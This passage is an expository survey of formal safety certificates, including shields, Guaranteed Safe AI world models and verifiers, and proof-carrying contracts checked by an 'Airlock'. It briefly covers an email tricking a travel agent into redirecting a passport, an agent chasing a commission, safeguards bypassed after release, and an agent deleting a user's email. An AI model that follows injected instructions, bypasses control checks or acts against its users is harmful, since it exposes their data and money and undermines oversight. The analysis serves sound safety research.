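When a large learned model makes a wrong prediction, it may be impossible to tell which part of the model to change. A proof that lists its premises separately makes the faulty one easier to find. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing shields in this form. An expert writes down the constants, the unknown quantities, the assumptions about them and the equations of motion. A proof then establishes safety for any valid bounds on the unknowns, and the system computes those bounds from measurements during operation.

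In one example, a train must stop before a given point. Its actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the commanded acceleration and θ and φ are unknown. If the strongest braking command is B, the train is certain to slow down at a rate of at least

b = θ_min·B − φ_max

and can stop from speed v within v²/2b. For instance, let v be 20 m/s and B be 1 m/s². With the early bounds θ_min = 0.6 and φ_max = 0.1, the shield allows for a stopping distance of 400 metres. If measurements improve these to 0.8 and 0.05, the distance falls to 267 metres, and the train may keep its speed for longer. The safety proof stays the same.

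In a second example, the track has an unknown slope, which adds an acceleration f(x) at position x. The expert assumes that f never exceeds a limit F and changes by at most k per metre. One rule for learning bounds is that if f is at most f₁ at position x₁, then it is at most f₁ + k|x − x₁| at x. Each rule has its own short proof, which lists the assumptions it uses.

Suppose k = 0.001, and the train has bounded f by 0.05 m/s² at the 1,000-metre mark. At 1,100 metres the rule gives a bound of 0.15. If the train then measures 0.2 there, and noise can't explain the excess, either k is too low or the first bound was wrong. The measurement is still consistent with an F of 0.3. If two measurements at the same position differ by this much, a wrong k can't explain it, because the distance is zero. The premise that the extra acceleration depends only on position is then probably false, perhaps because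 of wind. The engineer knows which line of the specification to revise and which proofs rely on it.

This diagnosis is a benefit of the format, but the shield does not perform it by itself. The shield of Feng and colleagues replaces a bound only when the new one is tighter, and new knowledge can only make the shield more permissive. This is reasonable while the premises are true. But if ice reduces θ from 0.8 to 0.7, the shield keeps the old lower bound of 0.8 and lets the train brake too late. The shield refines its estimates within the assumptions, so something outside it has to detect when an assumption has failed.

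### Repair after repair

All of these repairs come after the first violation. When high water and methane first occurred together, the original contract allowed the pump to do anything. If the pump ran and the mine exploded, repairing the specification afterwards would not help. The designer still needs a fallback or a weaker tier of guarantees for the first violation. With luck, a task generator produces that violation in a simulator, where it does no harm.

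Repairs also aren't guaranteed to keep up with an open-ended environment. In the toy maze generator, if the assumption is that no maze has more than 100 junctions, maze 101 violates it. The smallest repair raises the limit to 101, and the next maze violates that too. A method that looks only for the strongest assumption consistent with the last violation would repeat this forever. The sequence is learnable, so a designer who looks at the whole history could see the pattern and remove the limit, provided a controller exists that can meet the guarantee without one.

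Georgescu and colleagues say their search is also too slow to use while a system is running, and suggest preparing repairs in advance for violations the designer expects. This could work well for a locked bus, but not for a violation nobody foresaw.

With a fixed set of variables, a series of repairs must eventually stop, because there are only finitely many assumptions to weaken. It may stop only when the assumption is "true", which no environment can violate. By then the guarantees may be as weak as "the pump starts switched off". Even if each repair was the best available at the time, the final contract could be one that nobody would have accepted at the start.

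A designer can prevent this by marking some guarantees as ones that no repair may weaken. Choosing them requires knowledge of the domain, since "run the pump at high water" and "stop the pump for methane" are formulas of the same kind, and the designer must know that methane can explode to put the second first. If no repair can preserve a marked guarantee, the method should report that it has no certificate, and the operator can then decide whether to keep the system running.

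## Whether a certificate can cover the open world

Repairing an assumption after it is violated cannot prevent the first violation. A more ambitious approach is to model the world so thoroughly that nothing relevant to safety can violate the assumption. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people.

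### Guaranteed Safe AI

The proposal adds three components to an AI system:

- a world model, which describes what could happen as a result of the AI's outputs
- a safety specification, which describes the effects that people are prepared to accept
- a verifier, which establishes how far the AI satisfies the specification in the world model

Formally, the AI is a policy π that chooses actions based on past observations. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what may happen next. The specification ψ gives each pair of policy and model a number from 0 to 1, such as the probability that nobody gets hurt. The verifier computes or bounds ψ(π, m), and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permitted range. Ideally, the public would decide through deliberation how much risk to permit.

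Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot guarantee that an AI system is safe. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT over several months, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. A self-driving car's clean record over a million miles is evidence of a low failure rate only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to such cars. Using powerful AI is also likely to create unprecedented situations, so they advise designers to assume that the distribution will shift.

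Their argument needs three premises:

1. The world model covers every future effect of the AI and its environment that matters to the specification. Where feasible, it over-approximates these effects, which means that it allows everything that can really happen and possibly more.
2. The specification rules out the harm that people want to avoid.
3. The verifier's result is correct for this policy, model and specification.

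If all three premises are true, the guarantee holds in the real world. The first premise serves the same purpose as the linking assumption in Li and colleagues' transfer formula, but here it has to cover everything relevant to safety.

The third premise is closest to ordinary formal methods, and the usual objection to it is the amount of work it requires. Specialists have had to work hard to prove even simple properties of software. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest handing this work to an AI that learns only mathematics and computer science and can act only on a theorem prover. Nobody would have to trust that AI or understand its proofs, because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check them. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi point out in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) that language models already find formal proofs at scale. The objection is therefore becoming weaker, and the first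 two premises are harder to defend than the third.

### Allowing for a wrong model

The proposal doesn't require a perfect world model. When there is enough evidence to assign probabilities, the designer can use a distribution over several rival models. Otherwise, the model can contain a set of possibilities, and the verifier must check all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the second method for human behaviour because they doubt that anyone could build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate.

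They also show how doubt about the model weakens the guarantee. Suppose a designer has proved a specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With one step per second and an ε of one in a million, this lower bound is about 92% for a day and 7% for 30 days. The true probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm. One of their suggestions is to deploy the system for a limited time and then verify it again. But thirty one-day deployments carry as much total risk as one thirty-day deployment, unless the daily check makes ε smaller, for example by catching an outdated model.

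It is also unclear how the designer could know ε. About three million independent steps without an error would support a value of one in a million with 95% confidence, but only for steps from the same distribution. In an open-ended environment, the model may be wrong about situations that arise later. Learning from data doesn't remove this difficulty, because it only divides probability among the models the designer has included. If none of them has a variable for the client that bypasses the arbiter, no amount of data about requests and grants will add one.

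Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitoring the running system for signs that the world model is inaccurate, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. This is sensible, but a monitor can't detect an event that doesn't show up in the variables it tracks.

### From the model to the world

A proof relates a system to a model, but it doesn't relate the model to the world. Ciliberto and colleagues credit this point to Brian Cantwell Smith, who also used the moonrise false alarm as a warning. A further proof can't establish that the model matches the world, because it would need a second model to represent the world.

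The most demanding version of Guaranteed Safe AI tries to nearly close the gap by proving that the world model is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. Physicists' best theories are extremely accurate in the conditions where AI systems operate, so little doubt would remain about the laws. There would still be doubt about the facts they apply to. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't tell a designer whether a molecule is toxic, because this depends on what human cells are like, which someone has to find out by observation.

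A stronger version of the objection is that the world is too complex for any adequate model. They give three replies. First, the model can include its own uncertainty, as above. Second, an AI has to carry out complicated plans reliably to threaten humanity, and a world predictable enough for that is predictable enough for a good world model. Third, every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.

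The reply about complicated plans is weaker than it looks. A planner can choose a plan whose results are easy to predict, and it only has to predict the results of that plan. But a verifier has to account for side effects the planner could ignore. An AI can also do harm without predicting anything well, as when the OpenClaw agent lost an instruction and deleted its user's email.

The point about explicit beliefs is much better, because a regulator can challenge a written assumption and an engineer can monitor it. However, it shows only that other approaches have the same problem, and gives no reason to think the premise is true for any particular model.

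### A model wide enough to be true

A designer can make the first premise safer by allowing more possibilities in the model, but the AI may then be unable to do anything useful. Suppose a household robot must never be moving when it touches a person. It travels at 0.1 metres per second and needs one second to stop. If the model allows people to move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, the robot may move only when everyone is at least 2.1 metres away, so it can never bring a cup of tea to someone in an armchair.

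If the model instead limits people to 0.5 metres per second, the robot needs only 0.6 metres of clearance, which is close enough for the person to reach the cup. But a child who runs into the room violates this assumption. The wider model remains true in that case, but it rules out the task. The arbiter had the same problem, because without an assumption about the requests, no controller could grant every request immediately.

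Dalrymple and colleagues allow a system to combine different models, such as a very strict model of its own sensors and a looser one of the people around it. In their self-driving example, the full specification applies only in listed scenarios. Outside them, a backup system maintains a smaller core of safety requirements, using a world model with weaker assumptions. This resembles the tiers of D'Ippolito and colleagues and is probably the best answer to the objection, although the car's guarantee is most limited in the least familiar situations.

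### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model doesn't help if the specification omits the harm that occurs. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues define harm using a causal model in which each outcome has a utility from 0 to 1 and the situation has a default utility representing what is normal. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome with utility below the default and some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

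For example, an AI recommends a drug that gives the patient a utility of 0.7, while another drug would have given 0.9. The recommendation caused harm if the default is 0.8 but not if it is 0.6, even though the patient and the drugs are the same. The definition is precise once someone has supplied the utilities and the default, but people may disagree about both. Applying the definition to a complex world model is, they write, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

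Substitutes for a full definition of harm have problems too. A designer could forbid an AI from giving advice it believes is harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A simple measure that normally tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes against it. A designer could also use an algorithm to infer people's values from their behaviour, but even unlimited data may fit many different sets of values.

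Dalrymple and colleagues reply that almost every approach to AI safety has to state formally what the AI should do, so this problem isn't specific to theirs. They expect better AI to help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two candidate specifications differ. They also note that a specification for a whole system can be easier to write than one for its parts. For example, a designer can require a car not to hit anyone, even though nobody can write down what it means to recognize a pedestrian correctly in every image.

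Some useful specifications are simpler still. For example, a specification might say that a DNA synthesizer can't make certain pathogens, or that a computer rejects every login without the right credentials. These examples show that a certificate can be valuable even if no one can specify harm in general, as long as the dangerous action has to pass through a device that the designer controls.

### Certifying what passes through an interface

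Ciliberto and colleagues develop this narrower approach for AI agents that act through software tools. The agent runs in a sandbox and can affect the outside world only through a program called the Airlock. For each tool call, the agent must supply a proof that the call follows an agreed contract. The Airlock checks the proof and runs the call only if the proof is valid.

In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from a model and prompt that both parties fixed in advance. The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so the agent can't prove that the booking is allowed, and the call doesn't run. An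 email then tricks the agent into trying to send the passport to another address, and this fails in the same way. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the conflict of interest or the trick.

The statement to be proved depends on a model D of each tool. D(i, s, s′) means that state s′ may occur while the tool runs with input i from state s. If C is the set of constraints in the contract, the agent must prove the following for every state s that satisfies C and fits what the agent can see:

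(∃s′: D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (∀s′: D(i, s, s′) → C(s′))

The second part requires every state that the model allows to satisfy the contract, including states in the middle of the call. The first part requires the model to allow at least one state. Without it, a call that the model doesn't cover would satisfy the second part vacuously, and the Airlock would run it with no guarantee about its effects. (The full version also allows for changes while the Airlock checks the proof.)

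Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the constraints then hold from the start of the contract until it closes, even if the agent is malicious. The theorem assumes that the agent cannot bypass the Airlock, but it assumes nothing about how the agent thinks. This isolation also keeps the tool models narrow enough to be useful. If agents could act directly on a mailbox or bank account, a model that covered every agent might have to include a breach during every call, so no call could go ahead. The Airlock serves a similar purpose to the small circuit that keeps the arbiter's two requests apart.

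### Someone to answer for each assumption

The Airlock narrows the gap between model and world without closing it. A payment may be within budget in the records even though the provider charges an extra fee. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore claim real-world safety only under two more conditions. The records must remain true of the world, and if they satisfy the contract, every world consistent with them must be safe.

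The designer can sometimes prove part of this. In the payment example, the software enters each instruction in a protected register before sending it, so the register includes every payment the provider could act on, even if the connection fails before a reply arrives. But the total charge stays within the budget only if the provider respects the limit in each instruction, and the designer can't prove that by examining the Airlock.

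They propose to list such assumptions and assign them to people or organizations. For the travel contract, part of the list might look like this:

| Assumption | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The agent has no way round the Airlock | The Airlock's provider |
| The booking service sends only replies that its specification allows | The booking service |
| The software records each reply against the right request | The software's developer and operator |
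| A confirmed room stays reserved | The hotel |
| The clauses express the protection that the parties want | The family and the agency |

The list also records how the parties deal with each assumption. They may have a proof, a commitment from whoever is responsible, or measures such as testing and monitoring, or they may accept the risk. If a payment provider changes its access rules, for example, the parties can use the list to see which parts of the argument to review. A named person also has a reason to notice when an assumption fails, which makes a silent failure less likely.

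However, accepting responsibility for an assumption is not evidence that it is true. A promise of compensation may be enough for an unexpected fee, but it can't undo the disclosure of a passport.

The contract may also be wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues describe one that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates, so every call can satisfy it and the trip can still be useless. A cleverly written description could mislead the model that rates hotels. A contract can also protect both parties while harming someone else. The agent may also not find a proof in time, in which case the family won't overspend but won't have a holiday. Ciliberto and colleagues leave for later work whether people can write good contracts and agents can find the proofs with reasonable resources.

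### Safety requirements that outlast the task

A household robot's interface with the world is broader than a list of tools, because almost any movement can affect its surroundings. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu et al., 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord is caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The movement passes a check that the arm won't hit anything, but it pulls the pitcher off the table.

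They argue that a household robot should meet its specified safety requirements in unfamiliar situations, even when it can't do what the user asked. If it leaves the lamp where it is because it can't see where the cord goes, the task has failed but the pitcher is intact. They call this "safe non-completion".

The designer writes separate contracts for delivering a drink and for not spilling it on anyone. The delivery contract might assume a clear path and a familiar cup, while the spill contract should assume much less. A blocked path then releases the robot only from the delivery guarantee. Under a single contract, it would release the robot from both guarantees, as a broken invariant does under the strict reading of GR(1).

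The safety requirement must also hold when the task changes. If someone interrupts a robot while it is rinsing paint from a cloth, the cloth may still be dirty when the next task begins. Tsai and colleagues propose keeping the restriction on using the cloth until the robot has evidence that this particular cloth is clean. A log entry for the rinse isn't enough. They would also keep safety requirements separate from the user's instructions, so that a guest's request can't quietly override the homeowner's rule.

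Stopping is not always a safe way to abandon a task. In one experiment, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, which tilted the water by 22.3 degrees and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's motion, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop has to begin earlier, so the controller needs information about what the arm is carrying before an emergency occurs.

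The proposal is a research agenda with no new experiments. It assumes that the parts of the robot that perform tasks cannot bypass the safety mechanism, and that the robot still has enough information, time and control to act safely. An open-ended environment can easily violate the second assumption. In 30 trials of an earlier system on a four-legged robot, the remaining failures came from misinterpreting the situation or putting a safety boundary in the wrong place, not from failing to enforce a correct boundary. The sample is small, but it suggests that interpretation is harder than enforcement. A robot that cannot interpret its situation could still satisfy many requirements by refusing every task, so Tsai and colleagues want evaluations to distinguish tasks left incomplete for safety from tasks refused unnecessarily.

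### What each approach leaves uncovered

Guaranteed Safe AI and proof-carrying contracts are largely compatible, and differ mainly in how much of the world the certificate has to describe. Ciliberto and colleagues say their work develops the Guaranteed Safe AI approach for actions that pass through tools. Dalrymple and colleagues expect narrow successes, such as verified sensors and remote off-switches, to be useful even if the most ambitious plans fail.

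| | World model | Interface contract |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must model | Every effect relevant to safety | The controlled tools, the services behind them, and outside changes that affect the contract |
| Harm not covered even if the model is right | Whatever the specification omits | Whatever the contract omits, including harm to outsiders |
| How the guarantee could fail silently | Something happens that no variable in the model registers | A service breaks its rules while the records look normal |

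The interface approach works better when the harm has to pass through a few controlled channels, as with payments and passports. A designer can list the tools, examine the services behind them and ask someone to take responsibility for each. Nobody can yet do this for all the effects of a general-purpose AI, so a certificate that claims to cover them would deserve much less confidence.

But some kinds of harm don't happen at an interface. An Airlock can ensure that an agent sends messages only to approved people, but a permitted message could still persuade one of them to stop taking a medicine. Many agents can also cause harm together even if each keeps to its own contract. If a thousand travel agents all reserve rooms that they later cancel, other travellers may find every hotel full. The San Francisco taxis had this problem when each car's reasonable request for help added to a shared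 backlog. Certifying a system against such harm requires a model of the people it persuades or the resources it shares, so an interface contract can't replace that part of the ambitious proposal.
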